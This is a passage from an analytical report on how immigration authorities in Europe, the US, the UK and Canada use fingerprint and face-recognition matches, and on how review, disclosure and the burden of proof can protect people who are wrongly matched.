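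A reviewer also needs more than the two samples. The file may show that the applicant was in hospital, in prison or in another country when the other person's fingerprints were taken, which comparing the prints can't reveal. But information in the file can also mislead the reviewer, as the criminal records did in Stewart and Kukucka's face-search experiment.

The best solution is to split the review between two people. One compares the samples without seeing the file and records a conclusion. A caseworker then reads the file, including the applicant's explanation, and considers whether it fits that conclusion. If it doesn't, the caseworker should be able to send the samples to another expert without telling that expert why. Reading a file takes much longer than comparing two faces, so few offices could do this for every match.

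Finally, when a reviewer rejects a match, the authorities have to stop any action they were about to take because of it. Erasing a false Eurodac match does not by itself withdraw a transfer request that a colleague has already sent or release someone from detention. The simplest safeguard is a hold in the casework system that prevents anyone from ordering a transfer or removal based on a match until the review is complete. A reviewer should be able to extend the hold without a manager's permission, and a manager who lifts it should have to give reasons.

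A hold may give a person with a correct match time to disappear, or keep someone in detention longer. Reviewers should therefore take urgent cases first, and an office may need staff on call at night. IPIC already has a natural point for a hold, because staff must enter an accepted action in a second system before it goes ahead.

### What a review would cost

Checking 10,000 matches a week at three minutes each takes 500 hours, which is full-time work for about 14 reviewers at 36 hours a week. The table compares this with other arrangements, with the same reviewers as before and an assumed 15 minutes for each match an expert examines.

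| Arrangement | Hours a week | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Experts check only disputed matches, one in ten | 250 | 7 |
| One reviewer checks every match | 500 | 14 |
| One reviewer checks every match, and experts examine the objections | 656 | 18 |
| Two reviewers check every match, and experts examine any objection | 1,298 | 36 |

These are minimum figures. Reviewers cannot compare faces or fingerprints well for 36 hours a week, and they also take holidays and need training. If each reviewer spends 25 hours a week on comparisons for 44 weeks a year, the basic check needs 24 people instead of 14.

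The example is close to Eurodac's real workload. The roughly half a million matches in 2025 come to about 9,800 a week across all participating countries. A basic check of every match would occupy a few dozen people across Europe, though in practice it would take more. Thirty-one countries cannot easily share 24 reviewers, small countries need reviewers available even though they have very few matches, and a full fingerprint comparison may take longer than three minutes. The number of matches could also grow, because a correction proposed in the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum* (2025) would have Eurodac always search a country's own earlier records. The 2024 text provides for that search only on request.

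Whether the basic check is worth the work depends on how many matches are false. If one match in 3,000 is false, the check would find at most three or four false matches a week, and each would take about 150 hours of work to find. If the true number is ten times higher because most errors go unnoticed, each would take about 15 hours. Either seems reasonable when the alternative is to detain somebody or send them to the wrong country. The check is harder to justify when the applicant confirms the match and it agrees with the rest of the file.

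Checking only disputed matches is the cheapest option, but it misses errors that applicants don't dispute. All the wrongly matched applicants in the invented asylum office protested, whereas real applicants may not know about the match, may be too frightened to object, or may be children as young as six. An office with few experts could prioritise disputed matches, children, poor scans and cases heading for detention or removal, and check a random sample of the rest.

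The office also has to decide what happens to matches that reviewers don't reach in time. If unreviewed matches count as confirmed after a deadline, then in a busy month some will be confirmed without human review, even though no one decided to drop that safeguard. If they stay provisional, the authorities bear the delay, and they can hire more reviewers to shorten it.

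## Acting on a match during a stop or arrest

An officer who has stopped someone can't keep a match provisional until it has been reviewed, as an asylum office can, because the person isn't free to leave in the meantime. The officer works from a phone photograph taken in whatever light is available, with no trained examiner nearby. US immigration agents have worked this way since May 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify.

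### What the app does

In an email that leaked in June 2025, ICE told its staff to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. The agent photographs a face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection, whose software searches government records. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, describes the output in its *AI Use Case Inventory* as "possible matches" with biographical details. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the agent also learns whether the person has been ordered to leave the country.

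The search covers about 200 million images, according to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation that opposes the app. The images include photographs that CBP takes when people enter or leave the country. Nobody can decline a scan. The department keeps every picture for 15 years, including pictures of US citizens and of people who matched no record.

DHS says the app makes identification faster when officers have little information, and that it helps them protect victims. A correct match could end a stop early for a lawful resident who has left their papers at home. But agents also scan people who are not on any list, and in the hypothetical street stops described earlier, about one match in eleven was wrong.

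By February 2026 ICE had used the app 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That is about 380 scans a day.

DHS's 2025 inventory classes Mobile Fortify as "high-impact" and gives 20 May 2025 as the date it went into operation. The same entry lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process as still in progress, so agents were stopping people with the tool before its testing was finished. White House rules on high-impact systems gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, so DHS was not necessarily breaking them. ICE also states in the entry that it did not test or evaluate the matching software, because CBP owns it, so the agency making the arrests had no accuracy figures of its own.

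Street photographs are likely to make matching harder. The ACLU points out that NIST found even border photographs difficult to match, because heads are tilted, contrast is low and cheap cameras capture little detail. Photographs an agent takes outdoors with a phone will often be worse. Age can also add to the risk of a false match, and *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Border Patrol agents used the technology on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

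### Two scans of one woman in Oregon

On 30 October 2025, immigration agents in Woodburn, Oregon, followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list. They had not confirmed who was driving. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, agents had used Elite, an app that maps people who have had some contact with the immigration authorities, to help choose where to look. Some of those people have since become citizens.

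During the arrests, a CBP officer photographed a detained woman, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer testified that he "wasn't sure if it was her or not". He tried a second picture, and the app returned a different person. 404 Media, which obtained the testimony, reported in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* that both names were wrong.

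The team still took her to a detention centre in Washington state. According to The Daily Beast's *ICE agents bare surveillance tech use in deportation frenzy*, the team's arrest record stated that she had entered the country unlawfully, although she had come on a valid visa. ICE released her the next day without explanation and left her to find her own way home.

The software had matched the woman to two different people, so the officer needed no training to see that something was wrong. She had entered on a visa, so her own photograph was probably among the records. If it was, the software missed it and matched her to someone else each time.

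The scans did not cause the stop, and the officer did not treat them as proof, but the team still held her despite his doubt. An agent on another team testified that his colleagues had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Such a target gives officers a reason to make an arrest when they are in doubt.

A failed search also does not show whether someone is a citizen, because a citizen who has never held a passport and a migrant who crossed the border unseen could both go unmatched. In footage described by Truthout's *Newly released footage highlights ICE's use of facial recognition technology*, an agent says of another detained worker that "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him".

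One case out of 100,000 scans is not enough to calculate an error rate. The case became known because M-J-M-A- sued and the officer had to testify, so there may be other cases.

In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred agents in Oregon from arresting anyone without a warrant unless they first find probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get one. Federal courts in Washington, D.C., and Colorado had recently issued similar orders, according to Reason (2026). Kasubhai noted in the opinion that image searches could not definitively establish who M-J-M-A- was, and that only fingerprinting would have done so.

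In *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the government argued that a January memo had resolved the problem by telling agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape in every such arrest. Kasubhai doubted that agents followed the memo in practice. The government appealed in April, according to Yoder (2026).

Under this rule, even a correct match is not enough for an arrest without a warrant. It may show who someone is and that they have no right to stay, but it is little help in judging whether they would disappear. Someone with a job and children at a local school, for example, may be easy to find again a week later.

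### The dispute over "definitive" matches

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match in the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate.

This is one politician's report of what officials said, and both the department's own phrase "possible matches" and the Oregon officer's testimony are evidence against it. DHS did not clarify the matter, telling 404 Media in October 2025 that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

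A birth certificate has no photograph, so it doesn't prove that the person carrying it is the person it names. If someone presents one but matches the record of a foreign visa holder, the agent has good reason to ask more questions.

A biometric match can correctly identify a person but link her to an outdated file. A woman who became a citizen last year could match a file that still lists her as a foreigner, even though she carries a passport issued after the file was last updated. Agents who treat the match as definitive will overlook evidence that could correct the record or expose a false match.

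### A match as a lead

US police forces commonly say that they use a face match only as an investigative lead, and that officers must confirm the person's identity by other means. DHS had a similar rule. Its 2023 directive said that identification by face recognition could not be the sole basis for an enforcement action, as the privacy group EPIC and 24 other organisations pointed out in a letter (EPIC, 2025).

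That directive may no longer apply. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit in July over surveillance of people who watch and film immigration agents, alleges that DHS rescinded the directive in February 2025, three months before Mobile Fortify went into use. DHS removed it from its website at that time.

Other parts of DHS are more careful. According to EPIC's letter, CBP, which developed the app, checks other sources such as identity documents when there is a problem with a match at the border. The Transportation Security Administration does the same.

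The rule that a match is only a lead has not prevented wrongful arrests. The ACLU notes that police have jailed innocent people after face recognition errors, and that virtually all the known victims were Black. The rule can leave officers to decide what counts as confirmation. An officer who holds the phone next to someone's face and sees a resemblance has only repeated the software's comparison. Good confirmation is evidence that would probably be different if the match were wrong, such as fingerprints or a passport number that the issuing authority recognises.

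An agent in the street has minutes to find such evidence, whereas a detective may have days. Mobile Fortify can also capture fingerprints with the phone's camera, which could help. But according to an internal privacy document that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises, the app offers this step if the face search finds no match. An agent who receives a false match is therefore not prompted to take fingerprints, the check most likely to expose the error.

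Adding that check may raise a legal problem. In a recent ACLU case, a court ruled that police could not take fingerprints during a brief street stop, even if they reasonably suspected a crime. If the same limit applies to immigration agents, they would need the person's consent or grounds for an arrest.

### Extending face scans to local police

Local officers may soon act on these matches much more often. Under the 287(g) programme, police forces can take on some immigration enforcement, and the number of participating agencies has grown from about 150 to more than 1,000 since President Trump returned to office. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched an app for these agencies called Mobile Identify. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let them go.

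In June 2026 Cox reported on a further plan to give potentially more than a thousand local agencies an app that checks immigration status by searching hundreds of millions of images. Nate Wessler of the ACLU told him that the plan would draw police into immigration decisions they are not trained to make. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it was unclear how ICE would train the officers or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

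The same officer could work under two different standards. A face match in a burglary investigation would be a lead that needs confirmation, but in an immigration stop, an app like Mobile Identify would show the officer an instruction without the photograph or date of birth that might have made the officer doubt the match.

### Whether a database record can justify detention

Even when a match is right, the agent relies on a record that may be wrong. Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen born in California, was in custody on a drugs charge in 2012 when an ICE agent ran his name through several databases. One of them wrongly listed his birthplace as Mexico, according to Courthouse News. The agent issued a detainer, a request that the local jail hold someone for up to 48 hours so ICE can collect them. Gonzalez sued on behalf of everyone in a similar position in the Los Angeles region.

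In 2019 a federal judge barred ICE from issuing detainers there based solely on database searches. Cardozo AELJ's *Ninth Circuit Reversed and Remanded District Court's Ruling* (2020) quotes his finding that the databases often had incomplete data and significant errors, or were not designed to show whether someone could be deported.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that ban in September 2020. The court's summary, reproduced in Justia's *Gonzalez v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2020), identifies three errors by the judge. He had assessed the reliability of only six of the sixteen databases. He had assumed that a database must be unreliable for this purpose if it was not designed for it. And he had not asked whether ICE's decisions based on these searches were systematically wrong.

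The appeals court sent the question back to the trial judge, so its ruling neither forbids detaining someone on a database result nor establishes that such a result is enough. The ACLU cites the 2019 decision against the databases in its criticism of Mobile Fortify but doesn't mention that the appeals court overturned it.

The court sided with Gonzalez on another point, holding that if ICE wants to keep someone in custody on a detainer, a neutral decision-maker must promptly determine whether there is probable cause. The Congressional Research Service explains that ICE could go on issuing detainers but had to provide this check. The check comes too late to prevent a wrongful arrest, but it can shorten the detention that follows.

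A street scan needs more caution than the search in Gonzalez's case. He was already in a cell, where police could take his fingerprints, and the mistake was in the record. An agent scanning someone with a phone may see a record with a similar mistake, and the record may also belong to someone else. If the match and the record are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right about 81% of the time.

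Lawsuits can also come too late to stop a short operation. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued over the federal immigration campaign in the state, including what the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls a "Biometric Scanning Policy". On 30 November, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because many agents had left before the state and city sued, which made future harm speculative. *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ellis said she did not condone the administration's actions and allowed the plaintiffs to try again by 1 February. She decided only that they lacked standing to sue, so the legality of the scans remains undecided.

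### A sequence for the officer

An agency could turn the lead-only rule into instructions that an officer can follow in a few minutes. The officer would need a lawful reason for the stop before taking out a phone. The table shows how the officer would treat each result.

| Result | What it supports | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Nothing either way | Go back to the original reason for the stop |
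| Two scans give different names | No identification | Discard both results |
| The match agrees with the name the person gave | Strong evidence of identity | Check that the record is current |
| The match conflicts with the person's account or documents | An unresolved question | Check the claimed identity and call an examiner |
| Other evidence confirms the match, and a current record shows no right to stay | Grounds to seek a warrant | Arrest without one only if this person is likely to escape |

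The officer should ask for the person's name and date of birth and write them down before scanning. If the software then returns the same name and date, the match is almost certainly right, because a stranger's record would hardly ever have the same details. If they differ, either the person has lied or the software has made a mistake, and the officer can't tell which from the phone. A second scan that returns the same name adds little evidence, since the same software may repeat its error.

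A better test is to look up the identity the person claims. The government holds passport photographs, and the app's databases reportedly give access to state driving licence records. Comparing the face with the photograph on the claimed passport or licence is a one-to-one check, which is far less likely to produce a false match than a search of 200 million images. Someone using a sibling's identity might still pass, which is one reason for an examiner to review cases where both records seem to match.

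The examiner should work at a central desk that is open whenever agents are working, and should compare the photographs without knowing which answer the officer expects. Examining all of ICE's 380 scans a day at 15 minutes each would take about 95 hours, or twelve eight-hour shifts. Checking only the conflicting matches would take far fewer shifts, but the desk would need spare staff for raids, which produce many scans at once.

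A claim of citizenship should always trigger this call, whether or not the person has papers. So should a document in another name, or a clear difference between the person's age and the age on record. The officer may still suspect a lie, but should not be the one to dismiss the evidence.

The officer should release the person if the examiner rejects the match or the claimed identity proves correct, unless there is another lawful ground to hold them. The agency also needs a time limit, perhaps 20 minutes, after which an unanswered call to the examiner counts as a failure to confirm the match. As a result, officers will release some people who have no right to stay. If the suspicion is strong, they can investigate further and apply for a warrant. Daily arrest targets work against these rules, because a stop that ends in release takes time and doesn't count towards the target.

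If the officer makes an arrest, staff should take a full set of fingerprints at the first office they reach, before any transfer to another state, and compare them with the prints in the matched record. If the prints differ and staff have no other reason to hold the person, they should release the person that day and take them back to where the arrest happened.

The officer should record in the arrest report that they used face recognition, what each scan returned and what the person said in reply. Otherwise, the person's lawyer may not know there is a match to dispute.

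## Telling the person and giving them the means to challenge

Someone who knows that officials have matched them to a record still can't tell whether the match is right. They need information and help to contest it, and the state controls most of both.

| What the person needs | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Notice that officials used a match | Realising that there is something to dispute |
| The images or fingerprints from both records | Pointing out differences, or giving them to an expert |
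| The date and place of the other record | Showing that they were somewhere else |
| The method and its error rate | Arguing about how much the match proves |
| An independent expert | Getting a comparison from someone who doesn't work for the state |
| Time | Collecting papers, often from another country |
| A lawyer | Knowing what to ask for, and asking early enough |
| A halt to removal | Still being in the country when the answer arrives |

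A British case shows how much can depend on the third item. The man, known only as A, had good lawyers and was telling the truth, but he knew very little about the person the Home Office mistook him for.

### The man mistaken for a deportee

A, who lived in the UK, had waited four years for a decision under the post-Brexit residence scheme. According to his lawyers, whose account Garden Court Chambers published in March 2025, the Home Office blamed the delay on criminal charges it had to look into. A sent proof that he had no criminal record and, thinking the matter was nearly settled, took his mother abroad for a short holiday. On the way home, staff took him off the plane and told him the UK had deported him years earlier because of his long criminal record.

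At first the Home Office accepted that it had probably confused A's file with that of a deportee with a similar name, birth date and nationality. It told A to wait while it separated the files. Then it wrote to say that there had been no mistake, and that A was the deportee using another identity. It had apparently relied on a photograph in the deportee's file.

A's clean record was now little help, because a man living under an invented name could have a clean record under that name. A had to prove that he and the deportee were different people. The Home Office had told him little about the deportee, and the deportee had used false identities, so it was hard to find out more.

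A's lawyers showed that he was not the deportee, who had been in prison or immigration detention at times when A was studying at university and going daily to the gym and his local shops. After they applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, the Home Office conceded. A came home after nearly seven months and is seeking damages.

An alibi like this is strong because it can rest on records that other people made at the time for their own purposes. But the person has to know which dates to cover, because most people could find something for a particular month but hardly anyone can document every week of the past ten years. The Home Office could have given A the custody dates in the first week without naming the deportee. It could probably also have compared fingerprints, since authorities normally take them from prisoners and detainees.

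### Refugees matched to Kenyan students

Several refugees in Canada have faced a similar accusation, also based on photographs. A tribunal called the Refugee Protection Division can cancel refugee status that someone obtained by misrepresenting important facts. The government asked the tribunal to cancel the status of people it had accepted as Somalis, arguing that they were Kenyans who had entered on student permits. Many Somalis have no identity papers because their country long had no functioning government, so the tribunal had relied mostly on testimony when it accepted these people.

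Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh lost their status after the government produced photographs of two Kenyan students who resembled them. The women suspected that the border agency had used Clearview AI, a face recognition company that collects images from the internet, and they asked how the agency had made the comparison. The government refused to say, citing the Privacy Act. The tribunal accepted this and added that the agency would certainly not have used Clearview, because the company had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020.

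The Federal Court's *Barre v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022) overturned the tribunal's decision. Judge Avvy Go pointed out that the section the government cited covers information the federal police gather while working for a province, and nothing suggested that the police were involved. She also found it curious that the government relied on a privacy law when the only personal information it had disclosed was about the two students. Clearview's departure in 2020 proved nothing either, because the women said the agency had collected the photographs in 2016 and 2017.

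Go held that the method mattered whether or not the agency had used software. Software might be less reliable for women of colour, and if an analyst had made the comparison, the tribunal should have established this before admitting the comparison as evidence. The tribunal had also failed to explain its reasoning. It saw "great similarities" between Hosh and one student but didn't say what they were, and it identified Barre as the other student although one picture didn't show the hair or ears. Go sent the case to a new panel.

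The judge did not decide whether the agency had used face recognition. The law professor Gideon Christian thinks she accepted that it had (*AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System*), but she ruled only on what would follow if it had. The agency told Christian in 2023 that it does not use the technology in immigration enforcement.

Christian also describes the case of a refugee from Cameroon who had her picture taken for a driving licence in Ontario. Without telling her, the province's transport ministry ran the picture through face recognition, which matched her to another woman, and passed the result to the immigration authorities. They had her refugee status revoked. The tribunal refused her request to make the ministry's official testify about the match.

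Judges have since disagreed about how much the government has to reveal. In *Abdulle v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court ruled against a woman partly because she had never asked the tribunal for the method used to match the photographs. The government said it had used "traditional investigation techniques", which were never identified. She was also a poor witness, having admitted lying at her first hearing, and the tribunal had identified specific marks in both sets of photographs, including a scar on the chin.

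Two men named Ali then received opposite answers within four months. In March 2024, the Federal Court's *Ali v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024) held that the government had answered Muktar Hashi Ali's request by saying it had not used face recognition. The judge agreed with the tribunal that the method was irrelevant because the tribunal would compare the photographs itself. Muktar Ali had also recognised himself in every picture he was shown, apparently including one from the Kenyan student's medical examination.

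In *Ali v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)*, decided in July 2024, Federal Court judge Michael Battista held that refugees facing revocation of their status must be told where the evidence came from and how the government obtained it. In Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali's case, the tribunal had accepted a government lawyer's assurance that the process was "manual". Battista objected that the lawyer was Ali's opponent and had not given the assurance under oath. He thought more was needed because a refugee whose status is revoked loses it at once, has no right of appeal, and may also lose permanent residence and be barred from Canada for five years.

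Abdiqani Ali travelled to Kenya to prove that he was not Kenyan, and came back with a letter from its foreign ministry stating that a check of his biometrics had found no trace of Kenyan citizenship. The tribunal rejected the letter, partly because a colleague of its author had signed it and partly because Ali had kept no proof of his visit, such as a queue ticket. It also ignored his point that the student had a scar above the right eyebrow and he did not. After winning in court, he still couldn't work while the tribunal reconsidered his status, according to Hiiraan Online's *Did Canada use facial recognition software to strip this Somali refugee* (2024).

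Some of the government's accusations are well founded. In September 2025 the Federal Court upheld a revocation in *Said v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)*. The evidence included text messages in which the woman told her husband she was Kenyan. Her refugee claim also gave the address of the aunt who had invited the Kenyan student to Canada. The judge added that the tribunal may compare photographs without an expert.

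The government also won *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v Karshe* (2024) in the Federal Court. Yahya Karshe and a Kenyan man looked alike and were about the same age. They had married on the same day, to women with nearly identical names, and had arrived in Canada within four days of each other. An appeal tribunal had dismissed these similarities one at a time as coincidences, and the court told it to consider them together.

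### Why the search matters

A wider search turns up more lookalikes, just as a larger database produces more false matches, so the same degree of resemblance is weaker evidence. The tribunals in both Ali cases were therefore wrong to reason that the method makes no difference once they have two photographs to compare.

Suppose that one stranger in 10,000 looks enough like a refugee to convince a tribunal. If a tip leads the agency to one student and the faces match, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the agency instead searches 100,000 photographs, it can expect to find about ten such strangers, even if none of the photographs is of the refugee. In both cases, the tribunal would see two similar faces.

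An official who looks through 100,000 files by hand could find the same ten strangers. So when the government says it used no software, the refugee still needs to know how many photographs the agency compared and how it chose them.

The choice of photographs to search also affects the other evidence. An agency might sensibly look only at Kenyans of about the right age who arrived in the same month. A resemblance found among 200 such people is much stronger evidence than one found among 100,000. But the similar age and arrival date then add nothing, since the search selected for them. In Karshe's case, the wedding date and the wives' names are probably much better evidence than his age or date of arrival, unless the agency also used that date and those names to select the photographs.

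Tribunal members also have to judge the faces, and even the Sydney passport officers accepted some lookalikes. An agency with a national database can find much closer lookalikes than the ones used in that test. The Canadian rule that a tribunal needs no expert is reasonable when there is other evidence, such as the text messages and shared address in Said's case, but much less so when the photographs are the main evidence.

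### Getting a second comparison

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that people in the EU had no way to commission their own biometric test. Lawyers told FRA that cases about such data were rare and slow and that technical expertise was hard to find, according to *Information Sharing in the Dublin System* (Vavoula, 2021), which examines what asylum seekers can do about wrong information when one European country wants to transfer them to another. The lack of experts matters because courts trust them. In the British case RZ, an expert's visual check of the fingerprints was central to the tribunal's decision to accept a Eurodac match.

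A Dutch court tried to correct this imbalance in October 2019. A man from Ghana disputed a Eurodac match with earlier asylum claims in Italy and Switzerland, saying he had travelled through France. The government refused to let his own expert examine the match. The court in 's-Hertogenbosch noted that under EU rules a Eurodac match counts as proof only while there is no evidence to the contrary, so an applicant must be "allowed and enabled" to produce such evidence. The court relied on equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its evidence, and barred his transfer to Italy until the result of the investigation was known.

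The order included two things from the list, the expert and the halt to removal, and neither is much use without the other. If the expert's report arrives after the transfer, the applicant has to argue from another country, as A did. Vavoula also wants applicants to have the money for further investigation, since few could pay for it themselves.

Having outside experts check disputed matches need not be expensive. In the invented asylum office described earlier, applicants disputed 490 matches, of which 15 were false. Assuming each comparison costs €200, checking all 490 would cost €98,000, or about €6,500 per false match if the experts found all 15. Delay may be the bigger problem, because nearly all of those applicants would be wrong and some would dispute a match only to put off a transfer. Vavoula acknowledges this risk and suggests using the rules on court costs to limit it. A short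 deadline for the expert would also help.

A second comparison is the wrong remedy for some errors. In 2016 France wanted to send a Cameroonian man to Spain because Eurodac showed that he had applied for asylum there. An interview record from the Spanish authorities showed that police had in fact caught him crossing the border irregularly. This mattered because a country's responsibility for an irregular crossing ended after twelve months. A court in Nantes annulled the transfer, partly because of that record.

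### Rights that few people use

In principle, anyone can ask to see their Eurodac data. Vavoula reports 89 such requests in 2015 and 156 in 2016, and by 2024 the number had risen to only 419. Requests for correction were rarer still. From mid-2016 to early 2018, only two countries reported receiving any, and each received one.

Complaints to the data protection authorities were about as rare. In 2014 and 2015 only Denmark received any, and it received just two. The authorities couldn't reach either applicant because both had left the country. Only Ireland and the UK received complaints in the following two years.

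The border guards and consular staff whom FRA surveyed had seen too many mistakes for accurate data alone to explain the low numbers. Vavoula points to the obstacles. Officers struggle to explain the database while taking fingerprints, when applicants have more urgent worries. Few lawyers know this area of law. Some people can't produce the proof that an authority demands. One woman in Sweden needed a Syrian passport to have her data corrected and didn't have one.

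Authorities also face few consequences if they skip the explanation. In 2017 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held that a transfer stands even if officials failed to tell the applicant about Eurodac when they took the fingerprints. It reasoned that the duty to inform exists only to protect data rights such as correction. But a person who doesn't know about the record can't ask to have it corrected, and may first learn of a mistake from the transfer decision.

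A French appeal court took a similar view of the expert check, which EU law then required for every match. An Afghan man facing transfer to Italy complained that France had skipped the check. The court let the transfer go ahead because he had not seriously disputed the match. Vavoula considers this contrary to the text of the law and fears that authorities will skip more checks. The result was probably fair to this man, since he didn't claim to be someone else, but it would be unfair to an applicant who couldn't have known that the match was wrong. The expert check existed partly to protect such applicants.

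Irish courts reached a comparable result in a case about two Albanians. The Irish authorities had sent their fingerprints to the UK without giving the reasons that EU rules required, and learned that both had applied for British visas under other names. The courts held that the rule governed relations between governments and gave the applicants no right to challenge a transfer. The information from the UK contradicted what the applicants had said, so the judges' reluctance to discard it is understandable. Vavoula wants future EU law to set specific consequences for breaches of individual rights. If an authority omits a required notice or expert check, an obvious consequence would be to suspend the transfer until the authority corrects the omission. This would protect honest applicants without letting dishonest ones benefit from a clerical failure.

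### What the state can keep secret

Governments have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A file may name an informant or reveal a search method that people could then evade. If the match is wrong, the matched record belongs to someone else, possibly a refugee in hiding. An impostor who sees the whole file can also invent a story to fit it.

These reasons seldom justify withholding everything. In her 2022 ruling, Go drew on earlier decisions under which a government that refuses disclosure has to show that harm is likely, and a tribunal has to consider options between full disclosure and none. Various partial disclosures are possible:

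| Reason for secrecy | What the state could withhold | What it could still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting search methods | Software settings, sources of tips, other investigations | Whether a person or software searched, how many records, how they were selected, and the error rate |
| The other person's privacy | Name, address and family details | The photograph or prints, and the dates and places needed for an alibi |
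| Preventing made-up stories | The dates, until the person has given an account | The dates, immediately afterwards |

If an agency believes that even the number of records searched is sensitive, the tribunal can first read the material in private, as Canadian courts often do when a party wants to keep evidence secret. A security-cleared lawyer can also see the secret material on the person's behalf, as happens in some national security cases in Canada and the UK. The lawyer can test a search method well, but usually can't discuss the material freely with the person afterwards. This would not have helped A, who needed to know the dates himself to remember where he had been.

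Privacy is the easiest of these concerns to meet. Go and Battista both ordered the parties to remove the students' identifying details from the public documents, and nobody objected. The concern carries more weight when a request covers many people than when a refugee asks about the one record being used against them. *Federal Court stays order to produce immigration histories of potentially large class* (Carolino, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a Canadian court paused an order to produce the immigration histories of a potentially large group, including anyone the border agency had removed to Somalia.

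An official can guard against made-up stories by asking the person where they lived, studied and worked over several years, writing down the answers, and only then revealing the dates of the other record. An impostor then has to commit to an account before knowing which dates it must fit. Honest people will get some dates wrong, so the official should give more weight to documents than to memory. For A, this would have taken one interview and a few weeks to collect records.

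If the state cannot disclose even the images and the dates, it should not use the match against the person. Go cited a Canadian precedent for this. In 1986 a judge prohibited the country's parole board from considering information it had not disclosed to a prisoner seeking day parole.

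## Deciding who has to prove what

Disclosure doesn't settle every dispute about a match. The other country may have deleted its record, or the person may have no proof of where they were on a particular day five years ago. A judge still has to decide, and the outcome can depend on which side the law requires to prove its case.

### Burden, evidential burden and standard

The burden of proof determines who loses if the judge remains undecided. The evidential burden is a smaller duty to produce enough evidence to require an answer from the other side. The standard of proof is how sure the judge has to be. In most civil and immigration disputes in the UK, the standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not.

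Suppose the Home Office accuses a student of paying someone to sit her English test. The Home Office has the burden of proof because it alleges dishonesty. If it has only a rumour, it hasn't met its evidential burden, and she wins without having to respond. If it produces a recording of somebody else's voice, she would be wise to respond, but she doesn't have to prove her innocence. If the judge finds both accounts equally likely, the Home Office loses.

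Judges have blurred these rules. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Muhammad Shehzad and Another*, a 2016 case about alleged cheating, the Court of Appeal described an evidential burden that "shifts" to the accused person and back again. An earlier tribunal had compared the burden to a boomerang. In *DK & RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, rejected both descriptions. Each side presents its evidence once, and the law fixes the burden of proof beforehand.

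### Eurodac matches in British courts

The UK used Eurodac until the end of 2020, and older matches still come up in its tribunals. The first important ruling, *YI* (2007), went against the government. The Asylum and Immigration Tribunal heard the case of an Eritrean man whose fingerprints, according to Eurodac, the Italian authorities had taken in Pozzallo in June 2005. He said he had been doing military service at the time. The Home Office produced an email with the search result and a caseworker's memo, but no fingerprints and no photograph from Italy. It also produced, without explanation, a form stating "no matching records", apparently from an earlier attempt.

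The tribunal let the decision in the man's favour stand. It held that an applicant must have access to enough information for a "meaningful forensic rebuttal beyond mere denial". The applicant doesn't have to use that information, since someone who knows the match is right may prefer not to examine it.

The tribunal in *YI* had no evidence about how reliable Eurodac was in general, but it did have such evidence eight months later in *RZ* (2008). In that case, another Eritrean man said he had never left his country before June 2006, but his prints matched a set taken on the Italian island of Lampedusa in July 2005. The tribunal held that the Home Office must prove a disputed match on the balance of probabilities, but that judges should treat a match confirmed by a British fingerprint examiner as "determinative" unless there is "cogent evidence to the contrary".

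The burden of proof formally stays with the state, but a person who faces a confirmed match needs strong evidence to defeat it. That rule was easy to adopt in *RZ* because the man's own lawyers hired an examiner with more than 40 years' experience, who took fresh prints, compared them with both earlier sets and had no doubt that all three came from the same person. The tribunal did not have to choose between experts who disagreed, or consider how someone who had been wrongly matched might meet the test.

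A Home Office scientific officer told the tribunal that British examiners checking the computer's matches had so far found one false Eurodac match. That is a good argument for the examiner's check, and for applying the rule only to matches that have been checked. Since June 2026, EU law has required an expert only "where necessary", so a court elsewhere in Europe that adopted the British rule could give the same weight to a match that no one had examined.

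The case also shows how one piece of evidence can be mistaken for two. The Home Office's refusal letter said the Italian record included the man's name and date of birth, and the first judge thought this confirmed the match. But Eurodac held neither detail at the time. The email with the search result had apparently combined Eurodac's data with the man's British file.

Under the presumption in RZ, judges should accept Eurodac's data on where, when and why officials took the fingerprints, as well as the fingerprints themselves. These data are clerical entries that a fingerprint examiner can't check. The Cameroonian man whose transfer from France to Spain a court annulled had been matched correctly, but the entry gave the wrong reason for taking his fingerprints. He could show this only because a Spanish interview record happened to exist.

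Proving the match doesn't decide the asylum claim either. The applicant must show a risk of persecution, but to a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. A judge may therefore find that a man lied about being in Italy and still accept that he would be in danger at home.

### A stricter rule for transfers

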